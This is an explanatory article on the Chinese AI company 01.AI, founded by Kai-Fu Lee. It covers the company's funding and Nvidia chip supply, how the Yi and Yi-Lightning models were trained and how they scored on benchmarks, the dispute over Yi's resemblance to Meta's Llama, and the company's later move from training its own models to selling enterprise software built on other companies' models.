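# 01.AI (Lingyi Wanwu): Kai-Fu Lee's Company, the Yi Models and the Turn to Enterprise Software

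## What is 01.AI, and who paid for it?

01.AI is a Chinese artificial intelligence company. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor, founded it in Beijing in 2023 to build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its Chinese name, 零一万物 (Lingyi Wanwu), means roughly "zero, one, everything" and refers to the Tao Te Ching, the Taoist classic. Within eight months, it had released Yi-34B, a model that ranked first of its kind on a widely watched public leaderboard, and investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion.

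Lee's career explains how a new company could hire and spend so quickly. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988 for Sphinx, a program that recognised continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on. In 1998 he became the founding director of Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, and from 2005 to 2009 he ran Google's business in China. He then set up Sinovation Ventures, a Beijing venture capital firm. By November 2023 01.AI had more than 100 people, many of them his former colleagues from the American companies, he told Bloomberg in an interview that The Edge Singapore carried as *AI pioneer Kai-Fu Lee builds US$1 bil startup in eight months*. He also stayed on as chief executive of Sinovation. When investors in its funds asked how he would manage both jobs, he said that 40 hours a week at Sinovation left him 128, and that he could spend 86 of those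 on 01.AI.

Sources differ on when the company was founded. According to 创新工场 (2023), Sinovation's own announcement, Lee began leading the project in person in late March 2023 and unveiled the name and website after three months of preparation. TMTPost's *Chinese Tech Guru Kai-Fu Lee Unveils AI Large Model Company* (2023) reported the website on 4 July. Lee told Bloomberg that he began assembling the team in March and started operations in June. 01.AI's own *Company Overview* gives the founding date as May 2023 without explanation, but that is probably when the company was legally registered. Some accounts say the company became a "unicorn" (a private startup worth $1 billion or more) in under eight months, counting from March, and others say within six, counting from May. Both put the date in early November.

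### Why pretraining costs so much

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage, computers run the model over trillions of tokens of text. After each batch, they compare its predictions with the tokens that did come next and adjust every parameter slightly to make those tokens more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the next token. Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, so that the model learns to follow instructions or handle insurance claims, for example. It costs a small fraction as much as pretraining.

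A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Yi-34B has 34 billion parameters and 01.AI trained it on about 3 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took roughly 6 × (34 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹²), or about 6 × 10²³ operations. If an Nvidia A100, a standard chip for this work, sustains 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one chip would need almost 140 years. A thousand would need about 50 days, provided they can exchange results quickly enough to work as one machine.

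That is one successful run of a medium-sized model. A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model near the best available at its time, needs more parameters and more training tokens, and doubling both quadruples the arithmetic. Failed runs and experiments add to the total. In a January 2025 interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost, translated as Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025), Lee put the cost of 5,000 to 10,000 chips at $200 million to $300 million a year.

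A developer that has paid for pretraining can keep the parameters private and sell access, or it can publish them. An open-weight model has published parameters that anyone can download, run and modify under the terms of a licence. The press usually calls such models open source. Whoever downloads one gets the result of the pretraining for free and pays only for fine-tuning and the computers to run it.

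### What Lee wanted, and why he gave the weights away

In its announcement, Sinovation called language models a historic opportunity that China could not miss, and invited recruits who believed in artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It dismissed as mistaken or too narrow the ideas that only giant companies could afford to take part and that small models would be enough. By July 2023, TMTPost reported, the company was testing a model of 10 billion parameters internally and working towards 30 to 70 billion. In May 2024 Lee was still telling LatePost that he wanted to build the Microsoft of the AGI era. Eight months later he said that only technology giants could bear the cost of the largest models, which is close to a view Sinovation had dismissed in 2023.

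Lee released the weights for practical reasons. He told Bloomberg that most developers cannot afford the largest models or do not need them. 01.AI therefore chose 34 billion parameters so that the model would run on computers that were not prohibitively expensive, and it also released a 6-billion-parameter model for people with fewer resources. "It's a highly calculated decision," he said. Lee also wanted users outside China. Meta's Llama 2 was then the standard open-weight model, and he said he meant to offer the world market a better alternative.

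Lee planned to build the business on more than free models. In the same interview, he described proprietary versions for particular industries and a model with more than 100 billion parameters, already in development, that he intended to compare with OpenAI's GPT-4. The open release let developers anywhere test the work of a company with no track record.

### The money up to the end of 2024

Sinovation was the first to fund 01.AI, incubating the company and then lending it money to buy chips. "We basically bet the farm and overspent our original bank account," Lee told Bloomberg. By the autumn of 2023, Lee said, the company owed tens of millions of dollars for training and computing, according to *Kaifu Lee's 01.AI Becomes Unicorn, Debuts ChatGPT-Like Model, Report Says* (Liao, 2023), which drew on the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr. *Kai-Fu Lee predicts overhaul of China's AI industry* (Liang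 and Howarth) names Sinovation as an investor in the November round as well, but does not give the size of its stake.

Lee said that the November 2023 round valued 01.AI at more than $1 billion and that the cloud unit of Alibaba, the e-commerce group, took part. He did not disclose how much he had raised, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese AI Start-Up Achieves $1bn Valuation In Eight Months*. TechNode (2023), citing 36Kr, reported that Alibaba's cloud unit led the round.

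The company's funding over the next year is less clear. In December 2023 Verdict relayed a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that 01.AI was seeking $200 million from investors who deal in US dollars. *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* (Rai, 2024) reports that Lee told Bloomberg in May 2024 that he would close the second tranche of a $250 million "pre-Series A" round within a few weeks and start looking for Series A investors by the end of the year. In August, unnamed insiders told 36Kr that the company had completed a round of several hundred million dollars. Pandaily's *Kai-Fu Lee's AI Startup, 01.AI, Completes Financing Round* reports that they described the investors as an international strategic investor, Southeast Asian financial groups and several other institutions, but it names none of them and gives no valuation.

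These may all be reports of the same money, since a tranche due in June could easily have slipped to August. *融资数亿元，零一万物要搬去DeepSeek大本营了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 智东西, used the company database Tianyancha and counts only two rounds before 2026, in November 2023 and August 2024. But the second part of a $250 million round cannot amount to several hundred million dollars unless the first part was very small. Either the insiders were describing the whole round or 01.AI had found new investors over the summer. No source shows which is true, so the total raised by the end of 2024 is uncertain by a factor of perhaps two.

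智东西 adds that the company officially announced neither round and that both became known through the press. This is true of the August 2024 round but too strong for the November 2023 round, since the chief executive had confirmed the valuation and one investor on the record.

Whatever the exact total, the funding was small for a company building its own AI models. At the price Lee gave for 5,000 to 10,000 chips, $250 million would pay for about a year of computing.

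### Chips, and who owned them

American export controls shaped the company's first months as much as its investors did. In October 2022 the US government banned sales to China of AI chips above certain performance thresholds. Nvidia responded by blowing fuses on its A100 chips, which slowed the links between chips without reducing their processing power, Allen testified to the science committee of the US House of Representatives. The modified chip, the A800, was legal to export, as was the H800, a similar variant of the newer H100. In October 2023 the government changed the thresholds to block both.

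01.AI's first seven months fell within that gap, and Lee used them to buy Nvidia chips. "We have stockpiled a lot of Nvidia chips," he told Bloomberg in November 2023, a remark quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI Firm Stockpiled 18 Months of Nvidia GPUs Before Export Ban*. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips used for nearly all AI training.) He estimated that the supply would last about 18 months, but Tom's Hardware noted that this figure is hard to interpret because larger models need more chips. Lee was looking into Chinese chips for use after that. He expected the switch to be painful, Liang and Howarth reported, because engineers would have to rewrite programs built around Nvidia's software.

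By May 2024, Alibaba had provided additional H100s, according to Rai, and 01.AI had supplemented them with H800s. Lee said the H100s had entered China legally. The 2022 rules already covered that chip, and the article does not specify when or how 01.AI's H100s arrived.

In January 2025, amid rumours that 01.AI had sold its chips to Alibaba, Lee told 36Kr, "We don't own GPUs, so it's impossible for us to sell them." The quotation comes from *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, KrASIA's English version of the interview. His answer is hard to reconcile with all this. He said the company trained its models through cloud services, which means renting time on someone else's machines.

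Alibaba's supply of chips is the best partial explanation. If those H100s sat in Alibaba's data centres and 01.AI rented them, Lee could truthfully say that his company did not own them. That would not explain the chips that 01.AI bought in 2023 with Sinovation's money. Lee's denial is in the present tense, so 01.AI may have sold them before 2025. Another company may have owned them from the start, or part of the "stockpile" may have been prepaid computing time. No published account confirms any of these guesses. The answer matters for judging the company's finances. Two thousand H100s would be a $60 million asset at about $30,000 each, the price that Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs* used in November 2024. If 01.AI rented the chips, it instead had an ongoing expense and depended on its supplier, probably Alibaba, which was also a major shareholder.

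### One of six tigers

In 2023, 01.AI was competing with Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and dozens of other startups that were training their own models. Local media called this "a war of 100 models". The press named six of the startups the "AI tigers": Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai), Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. Zhipu and MiniMax had a head start because they began before 2023.

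Lee made 01.AI the best known of China's model startups abroad, but some of its rivals had higher valuations. Its last published valuation in this period was about $1 billion, in November 2023. In March 2024 Fortune (2024) reported that Alibaba was leading a $600 million round for MiniMax at a valuation of $2.5 billion. That August Pandaily (2024) reported market rumours that Moonshot was valued at $3.3 billion, and later in the year Zhipu raised money at a valuation of 20 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, according to KrASIA's *Nvidia deepens foothold in AI market*. Alibaba also backed some of 01.AI's competitors. Bloomberg counted at least three Alibaba-backed model startups in November 2023, and Alibaba was training its own models too.

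In December 2023, Lee told The Information that Chinese developers were in a "qualifying round", in which each had to prove that it could build a high-quality model before anyone asked about revenue. He predicted that a few big winners would remain, a handful of others would bow out with dignity, and most of the rest would give up midway or turn to narrower work, such as applications for particular industries. According to 张 (2026), in *李开复的AI新战场，为何是杭州？*, Zhipu and MiniMax, two of the six, have since listed their shares, Moonshot and StepFun still build general-purpose models, and Baichuan has gone into medicine.

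As of December 2026, 01.AI is headquartered in Hangzhou, where city and district state investors agreed in October to invest several hundred million yuan in the company. It fine-tunes open-weight models and sells them to enterprises packaged with data software, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*. It hopes to list in Hong Kong in 2027, according to 信報's *IPO丨AI六小虎零一萬物謀明年香港上市*.

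## How were the Yi models built, and how good were they?

01.AI built Yi-34B as a standard transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all language models. It concentrated on the training data because it expected cleaner text to matter more than a new design. The company wrote in its technical report, *Yi* (2024), that it would rather have 3 trillion carefully filtered tokens than 10 trillion lightly filtered ones.

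Most of the filtering dealt with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. 01.AI first used simple rules to remove pages from blocklisted sites, pages full of stray symbols or broken lines, and repetitive pages. It then applied trained filters. One measured perplexity, which is how badly a small language model predicts a text, and removed pages that scored far above average because they are often garbled. Another favoured pages that resembled Wikipedia, a third caught pages stitched together from unrelated sentences, and a fourth removed toxic material. The filters were most necessary for Chinese pages, because more of them contained pornography and gambling. The company then grouped the remaining pages by meaning and dropped the groups it judged to be of poor quality.

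The web also contains many copies of the same text, and training on them wastes computation and tends to make a model memorise them. 01.AI removed near-copies with a method called MinHash, which breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words, turns each run into a number with a fixed rule, and keeps the smallest number. It repeats this with many different rules. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals the fraction of their combined runs that they share, so the software can find near-copies by comparing short lists of numbers instead of whole pages. A second pass deleted exactly matching passages. This left 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese.

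The evidence that filtering explains Yi's performance is indirect. 01.AI pointed out that Yi-34B and Alibaba's Qwen-14B usually outscored Falcon-180B, a far larger model with presumably worse data. But those models also differ in many other ways, and isolating the effect of filtering would require training the same model on filtered and unfiltered text.

### Why 34 billion parameters?

01.AI trained Yi-34B on 3.1 trillion tokens, or about 91 per parameter. This is far more than the compute-optimal amount, which produces the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. The usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, and 01.AI itself estimated about 1 trillion tokens for a model of this size, or about 30 per parameter. Training a smaller model past that point costs more than training a larger one to the same quality, but the smaller model is cheaper to run.

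The size also suited Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, 34 billion parameters take up 68 GB. Rounding each one to 4 bits cuts that to 17 GB. The model also needs some working memory, and 01.AI's repository page, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, lists 19 GB for one request at a time and 30 GB for sixteen at once. The company said rounding reduced accuracy by less than 1% on two knowledge tests. Its own results show a slightly larger drop on one of them, MMLU, where the chat model's score with no worked examples in the prompt fell from 67.6 to 65.8 after rounding to 4 bits.

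01.AI took the same view of fine-tuning data. It used fewer than 10,000 dialogues, and its engineers checked and polished every one. Training ran for 300 steps of 64 dialogues, so the model saw each example about twice. In early experiments this small set gave better results than several hundred thousand examples from public collections. But the company soon moved to much larger sets. It fine-tuned Yi-1.5, released in May 2024, on 3 million samples, according to the model page *Yi-1.5-34B-Chat*, and Yi-Lightning on 1.6 million.

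### Strong on knowledge, weak on code

The *Yi* report includes these scores for Yi-34B before fine-tuning, alongside the models that 01.AI most wanted to match. Higher is better.

| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | C-Eval (Chinese exams) | BBH (reasoning) | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 81.4 | 54.3 | 32.1 | 40.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.7 | 50.1 | 64.9 | 38.4 | 35.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.1 | 52.5 | 70.1 | 54.8 | 35.6 |
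| GPT-4 | 83.0 | 69.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 66.1 |

Yi-34B beat Llama 2 70B, with half the parameters, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from law to physics. It also beat GPT-4 on Chinese exams. It was poor at coding, scoring 23.2 on HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, while Mistral 7B, a model about a fifth of its size, scored 30.5. 01.AI said it had kept the share of code and mathematics in the pretraining data low because later training could add those skills. That explains the coding score, but it less clearly explains the weak result on BBH, a set of hard reasoning puzzles.

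Small differences between these scores mean little because 01.AI used published scores where they existed and ran its own tests otherwise. It also found that prompts and how answers were processed could change results significantly.

Users rated the chat version, Yi-34B-Chat, close to GPT-3.5. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, has users choose the better of two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and converts their votes into chess-style ratings. On 21 December 2023, Yi-34B-Chat had a rating of 1110, compared with 1117 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1243 for GPT-4 Turbo. The company's description of Yi as near GPT-3.5 was therefore fair for conversation, though not for programming.

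### Did 01.AI copy Llama?

Days after the release, a developer with the user name ehartford posted a request on Hugging Face, the website where most open-weight models are available, for two of Yi's tensors to be renamed to match Meta's Llama. A tensor is an array of numbers, here a block of the model's parameters, and software finds each block by its name. The developer noted that Yi had exactly the same architecture as Llama except for those two names. Developers had already built many tools for Llama, and the tools would also work on Yi if the names matched.

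The request was friendly, but some media outlets took it as proof that 01.AI had hidden its debt to Meta. Richard Lin, the Yi team's open source director, apologised in the same thread. He wrote that engineers had renamed parts of the code during training experiments and forgotten to change them back before the release. The company stressed to Chinese outlets that Yi's design was based on GPT's proven structure, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's AI large language model Yi used Meta's Llama architecture* (2023). It also denied intending to hide the model's source, as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model* reported. On 15 November it uploaded a version with Llama's names. Lin's explanation is plausible, since engineers often relabel a component when they try out variants of it, but nobody outside the company can check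 it.

01.AI reused Llama's architecture, and the *Yi* report acknowledges that Yi's code is based on Llama's. The company says it trained the parameters from scratch, and their dimensions support this. Yi-34B's layers are 7,168 numbers wide. No Llama model that Meta had released by then had that width, so 01.AI could not have copied the parameters directly. Yi's vocabulary of 64,000 tokens is also twice the size of Llama 2's.

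The accusation returned in February 2024, when The New York Times wrote that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology by training it with new data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains open models, replied that the newspaper had misread the Hugging Face thread. Researchers outside Meta had invented the features that separate Llama 2 from the original 2017 transformer. Google researchers had published two of them, and Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, had introduced the method of tracking word positions. Meta had not released its training data or training code, so 01.AI had to build its own.

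EleutherAI was right about the technology, but the complaint about credit has more merit. An AI entrepreneur in Hangzhou told the South China Morning Post that developers should acknowledge a borrowed architecture, much as researchers cite a paper. 01.AI now does this on its repository page, where it thanks the Llama community.

Commenters in the thread also argued about licensing. One pointed out that the Llama 2 licence covers Meta's code as well as its parameters and forbids using either to improve a rival language model. A developer who had helped bring Llama to Hugging Face's software library answered that the library's code did not fall under Meta's licence, so Yi could adopt the Llama names freely. That answer settles the matter for people who run Yi through the library, but it does not show which version of the Llama code 01.AI's engineers started from.

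### From a restrictive licence to a free one

Yi's own licence was at first much less open than the term "open source" suggests. The version of 4 November 2023 required written permission for any commercial use. Less than three weeks later, 01.AI replaced it with the *Yi Series Models Community License Agreement* (2023), which only required businesses to submit a registration form. The new agreement still banned military use, applied mainland Chinese law, and sent unresolved disputes to a court where 01.AI was based. It also let the company revoke the licence, which was a serious risk for anyone building a product on the model.

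01.AI released Yi-1.5 in May 2024 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use and cannot be withdrawn at will by the licensor. It then moved the older models to the same terms, which removed the old licence's ban on military use. In *license update*, Chen-01AI, a member of the company's developer relations staff, told people who had published modified versions of Yi that they could switch too. 01.AI did not release the training data, which the European Open Source AI Index's *Yi* entry lists as undocumented, so outsiders can modify the models but cannot rebuild them.

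01.AI expanded the Yi family quickly. Within days of the first release, it added versions that accept 200,000 tokens of text at once. In January 2024 it released Yi-VL, which can also interpret images, and in March it released Yi-9B, which it made by adding layers to the 6-billion-parameter model and training it on another 0.8 trillion tokens. For Yi-1.5, it trained the original models on 500 billion more tokens to improve their code and mathematics. It later released Yi-Coder, a model for programming, under the Apache 2.0 license. The company kept Yi-Large, its flagship of spring 2024, proprietary.

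### How Yi-Lightning saved computation

01.AI launched Yi-Lightning, its last flagship of this line, on 16 October 2024. Whereas Yi-34B uses all its parameters on every token, Yi-Lightning is a mixture of experts, in which many layers contain a small router and a set of sub-networks called experts. For each token, the router gives every expert a probability, and the layer runs only the few experts with the highest probabilities. A model can therefore hold a lot of knowledge without using all of it for every token. The *Company Overview* gives Yi-Lightning's size as 100 billion parameters but does not say how many are active for each token.

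Routers have a known failure. An expert that does slightly better early on receives more tokens, learns more from them and becomes more attractive still, until most of the others sit idle. Developers counter this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise. As 01.AI explains in its *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), it started from a standard version:

L = α · N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

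Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens for which the router gives expert i the highest probability, Pᵢ is the average probability it gives expert i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If 64 experts are used evenly, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/64, and the penalty is α. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability close to 1, the penalty is about 64α. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the router's probabilities for the busiest experts.

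01.AI found this too restrictive, however carefully it tuned α. If a batch of text contains a lot of Chinese poetry, for example, an expert that handles poetry well should receive more than its share. The practical problem is uneven load on the hardware, because the experts are on different chips and the busiest chip holds up the rest. The company therefore computed the same penalty separately within groups of experts that share hardware, and again within smaller partitions of each group, to even out the traffic between chips. It kept the original penalty across all experts, but with a weight of only 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ for the group penalty and 10⁻³ for the partition penalty.

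A second change reduced memory use. When a language model generates text, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer to avoid recomputing them. For long documents, this store can take up more memory than anything else. In Yi-Lightning, three of every four attention layers cover only a sliding window of recent tokens, while the fourth covers the whole text. Consecutive whole-text layers also share one store, which halves the memory they need.

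01.AI reports a saving of up to 82.8% but does not give the window size or the text length behind the figure. The figure implies only that the window was one-sixteenth of the text length. If the text had 64,000 tokens, the longest that the company trained the model to handle, the inferred window would be 4,000 tokens. Four ordinary layers would then store 4 × 64,000 = 256,000 tokens' worth of keys and values, while Yi-Lightning's four layers would store 3 × 4,000 + 64,000 / 2 = 44,000, which is 82.8% less.

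### Sixth in the world?

After pretraining and fine-tuning, 01.AI trained Yi-Lightning on preferences. It first built a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, by training it on public collections of comparisons and then on ratings from its own annotators. Yi-Lightning generated several answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected the best and the worst. 01.AI then used direct preference optimisation to raise the probability of the best answer relative to the worst. In two further rounds, the latest version of the model generated 16 new answers to each prompt, so that it learned from its current mistakes.

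This is close to what Chatbot Arena measures. Yi-Lightning entered its ranking in sixth place, tied with xAI's Grok-2. It scored 1287, against 1285 for the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A two-point lead is practically a tie, since it implies that people will prefer Yi-Lightning to GPT-4o in about 50.3% of comparisons. Lee said at the launch that the best Chinese and American models were only five months apart, according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024).

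Results on academic tests were more ordinary. 01.AI compared Yi-Lightning with five leading open-weight models on eight such tests. On the four with answers that a program can check, Yi-Lightning came second of the six models in science questions (50.9, against 53.0 for the largest Llama 3.1) and in mathematics (76.4, against 82.7 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5), fifth in coding, and last in following precise instructions. On the other four, GPT-4o judged how good the answers were, and Yi-Lightning came first in every one.

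The company said it had paid more attention to its staff's assessments of the model than to academic scores. For example, it had not forced the model to give mathematical answers in the fixed format that some tests require. That could lower its mathematics score by a few points, but it is a poor excuse for coming last in a test of following instructions, many of which concern format. A simpler explanation is that preference training taught the model to write answers people like. This improves a chatbot but does not make its answers correct, and voters often cannot tell whether a long proof or program works.

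The 2025 news digest *Alibaba outdoes itself with latest open models* reported that researchers from Cohere, Stanford, MIT and the Allen Institute for AI had accused the Arena of giving big technology companies unfair advantages. A startup such as 01.AI would not obviously have benefited, but the accusation weakens any claim based on an Arena ranking.

### Did it cost only $3 million?

Lee said his team trained Yi-Lightning for $3 million on 2,000 GPUs. TechRadar's *OpenAI spent $80M to $100M training GPT-4* compared this with the reported cost of training GPT-4, which came out a year and a half earlier.

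The $3 million figure is believable for one training run. At $2 per GPU-hour, a reasonable rental price for an Nvidia H100 at the time, it would buy 1.5 million hours, or 2,000 chips for 31 days. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times what Yi-34B needed. That would be enough, for example, to train a model with 20 billion active parameters on some 18 trillion tokens. 01.AI has published neither the number of active parameters nor the number of training tokens, so the real numbers may be quite different.

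A month of chip time is a small part of the cost of developing a model, though. The figure excludes failed runs and the experiments that settle the design, and the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* describes "extensive experimentation" on the data mixture alone. The figure also excludes salaries, annotators, and the computing needed to filter text and generate artificial training examples. If 01.AI owned the chips, it omits most of their purchase price too. The yearly chip bill that Lee described to LatePost, in the hundreds of millions of dollars, is a better guide to the cost of continuing to develop competitive models.

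01.AI appears never to have released Yi-Lightning's weights. The technical report offers the model only through the company's developer platform, the repository page does not list it for download, and *Yi (01.AI)*, on the reference site systems-analysis.ru, describes it as closed. The company later shut off access through the platform, so outsiders can no longer repeat the tests. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from 01.AI's former rivals in China and trail the strongest American systems by some months.

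## Why did 01.AI stop training large models, and what does it sell now?

When 01.AI launched Yi-Lightning in October 2024, Lee denied rumours that several of the six tigers had given up pretraining. TMTPost quoted him as saying that 01.AI "will never abandon pre-training". Within three months, most of the company's pretraining staff had moved to Alibaba.

In mid-December 2024, 01.AI told its pretraining team and its infrastructure team, whose engineers kept the training computers and their software running, that they were being reassigned. By the end of the month Alibaba had offered them jobs, according to KrASIA. The pretraining staff were to join Tongyi, the division behind the Qwen models, and the infrastructure staff were to join Alibaba's cloud unit. On 2 January 2025, 01.AI and Alibaba announced a joint laboratory for industrial models. Four days later a rumour spread online that 01.AI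 had sold both teams, and Lee denied it that evening.

### Was it a sale?

According to TechNode, 36Kr reported that 01.AI had laid off everyone on both teams, including staff in Silicon Valley, before Alibaba made its offers. In the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Wu and Lu (2025) cited unnamed sources who said the deal covered about 60 pretraining staff and the companies had agreed on a price. Lee replied on WeChat that 01.AI was not selling the team, its infrastructure or its computing resources. He told LatePost that people who wanted to work on the largest models had joined the laboratory as Alibaba employees, and that 01.AI had kept a small group for training and infrastructure.

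In both versions, most of the two teams moved to Alibaba, and Alibaba did not buy the company. The versions differ on whether the staff had a choice and whether Alibaba paid for them. When 36Kr asked Lee about the choice, he declined to go into specifics. When LatePost asked whether Alibaba had paid anything beyond taking on staff, he would not disclose the details but said it was "not a company asset acquisition", in Wallstreetcn's translation. His wording does not rule out payment in another form, such as a licence fee or free computing time. Neither company has published the terms.

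The pretraining team had been losing people for months. Its leader, Huang Wenhao, left for ByteDance in August 2024, and Li Xiangang, another core member, returned to the property company Ke Holdings at about the same time. Lee later recalled that a third of the desks were empty after the reorganisation. He asked the remaining staff to look at him and smile when they passed in the corridor, according to 虎嗅's *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* (2026).

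### Lee's case against the largest models

Lee said 01.AI decided to stop training large models in the early summer of 2024. On 13 May he released Yi-Large and said that 01.AI had started training Yi-XLarge, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, according to Pandaily's *01.AI Releases A Trillion Parameter Closed-Source Large Model ‘Yi-Large’*. He dropped Yi-XLarge within weeks. He told LatePost that Yi-Large had turned out to be neither fast nor cheap, and that he had to choose between spending more on a bigger model and building a company that could make money. By the third quarter he saw that 01.AI had to change course, and talks with Alibaba followed.

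This timetable fits poorly with his promise in October, although he still meant to pretrain models of Yi-Lightning's size. But he was about to lose most of the people who could do it.

Lee's argument is mainly financial. The chip bill he quoted, $200 million to $300 million a year, would have been roughly 14 to 21 times 01.AI's 2024 revenue of more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million). Lee said that a startup losing 5, 10 or 20 times its revenue has no answer when investors ask how it will ever turn a profit.

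He also thought that bigger models were giving less for the money. Developers had relied on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's predictions improve steadily as its parameters, training data and computation grow. Lee said that going from one chip to ten might multiply the value by 9.5, while going from 100,000 to a million might only triple it. He cited no measurements, and he was inconsistent about how much this mattered. He told LatePost that the industry had gone from believing in scaling laws to doubting them in a year, but told 36Kr the same week that this doubt was not behind the decision. The cost argument would hold even if scaling had continued as before, because 01.AI still could not have paid for the next few models.

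Lee still saw a use for the largest models, which was to teach smaller ones. The technique is called distillation. In ordinary pretraining, if the text reads "The doctor prescribed antibiotics", the model gets credit for predicting "antibiotics" and none for "painkillers", which would have made just as much sense. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. Training minimises

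L = −Σ p(x) · log q(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. L is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A teacher that gives "antibiotics" 50%, "painkillers" 20% and "umbrellas" almost nothing tells the student in one example what it would otherwise need many sentences to learn.

This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities. A looser version needs only the teacher's text. The teacher labels data or writes new examples, and the student trains on them. Lee described this version to LatePost, saying that models like Yi-Lightning stop improving after a certain amount of real text and that a teacher's synthetic examples can improve them further. 01.AI could not afford to train a teacher, so Alibaba would do it and 01.AI would concentrate on small, cheap models. Lee compared this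 to making a good phone app, which doesn't require rebuilding Android.

The plan was vulnerable to open models. Once someone publishes the weights of a strong large model, any company can use it as a teacher to train smaller ones, and once good small models are also free, companies have little reason to train their own. Lee partly conceded this, telling LatePost that no company should insist on pretraining when its results no longer beat open models, but he maintained that no open model could yet replace Yi-Lightning. Less than two weeks earlier, DeepSeek, an AI laboratory in Hangzhou, had published the weights of its V3 model.

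### Did DeepSeek force the change?

The dates support only part of Stanciuc's 2026 claim that DeepSeek's open-weight releases had "collapsed the economics of model training" and that Lee then conceded the race.

| Date | 01.AI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2024 | Announces Yi-XLarge, then drops it | Releases V2 in May |
| Mid-December 2024 | Tells its teams about the move | |
| 26 December 2024 | Staff receive Alibaba's offers around this time | Releases V3 |
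| 2 January 2025 | Announces the joint laboratory | |
| 20 January 2025 | | Releases R1, its reasoning model |
| 17 March 2025 | Launches a platform for using DeepSeek's models | |

The price war that followed DeepSeek's V2 may well have influenced Lee's decision to give up the largest models. V3 and R1 came too late to explain it. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens for V2, and Alibaba responded by cutting some prices by up to 97%, according to DW (2025). This happened just as Lee was deciding that Yi-Large was too expensive, although he did not name DeepSeek among his reasons in January 2025. Lee was not the only one reconsidering. 36Kr had reported in 2024 that two of the six tigers, which it did not name, were already shrinking their pretraining teams, according to KrASIA.

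DeepSeek explains the next step much better. In January Lee was still promising to pretrain models, though none larger than Yi-Lightning, and said a second version of Yi-Lightning was in development. 01.AI seems never to have released it. On 17 March the company launched WanZhi, a platform that let businesses run DeepSeek's models. It offered both V3 and R1 and a choice of chips, including Huawei's Ascend (Zhang, 2025). Lee said it cost less than major competitors' systems (Lv, 2025, *China’s 01.AI Unveils Enterprise LLM Platform for Businesses Seeking to Use DeepSeek*). In an interview three days later, he compared DeepSeek to the kernel of Windows, the core that users never see, and 01.AI's platform to the rest of the operating system. 01.AI had chosen to "fully embrace" DeepSeek, according to the company's own account of the interview (零一万物, *彭博社对话李开复*).

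The Financial Times reported that month that 01.AI had stopped pretraining large models because of the cost, according to News Minimalist's *Chinese AI start-ups are reshaping business strategies*. Other outlets still wrote that it had abandoned only trillion-parameter models, so it is unclear when it stopped training smaller ones. By July 2026 Lee was telling Bloomberg that 01.AI no longer built any foundation models. It seems most likely that 01.AI stopped training frontier models because of the cost, and that DeepSeek then removed its reason to train smaller ones.

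### The tigers that kept training

In March 2025 Lee predicted that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would be the only Chinese model developers to survive (Bloomberg, *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout*, 2025). So far the forecast looks wrong. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and was worth about $62 billion by August. MiniMax has also listed. 虎嗅 put Moonshot's valuation at about 330 billion yuan in July 2026. Stanciuc gave a much lower figure of $30 billion that month, but even that is about 30 times 01.AI's last published valuation. Zhipu also makes the GLM models, which 01.AI now adapts for its clients.

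Investors were far more patient with these companies than Lee expected. He had argued that a startup burning $500 million a year would come under immediate scrutiny even if it had raised more than $1 billion. Their patience does not mean that training large models is profitable. Zhipu ran so short of computing power in February 2026 that it restricted new sign-ups, and its shares fell 23%.

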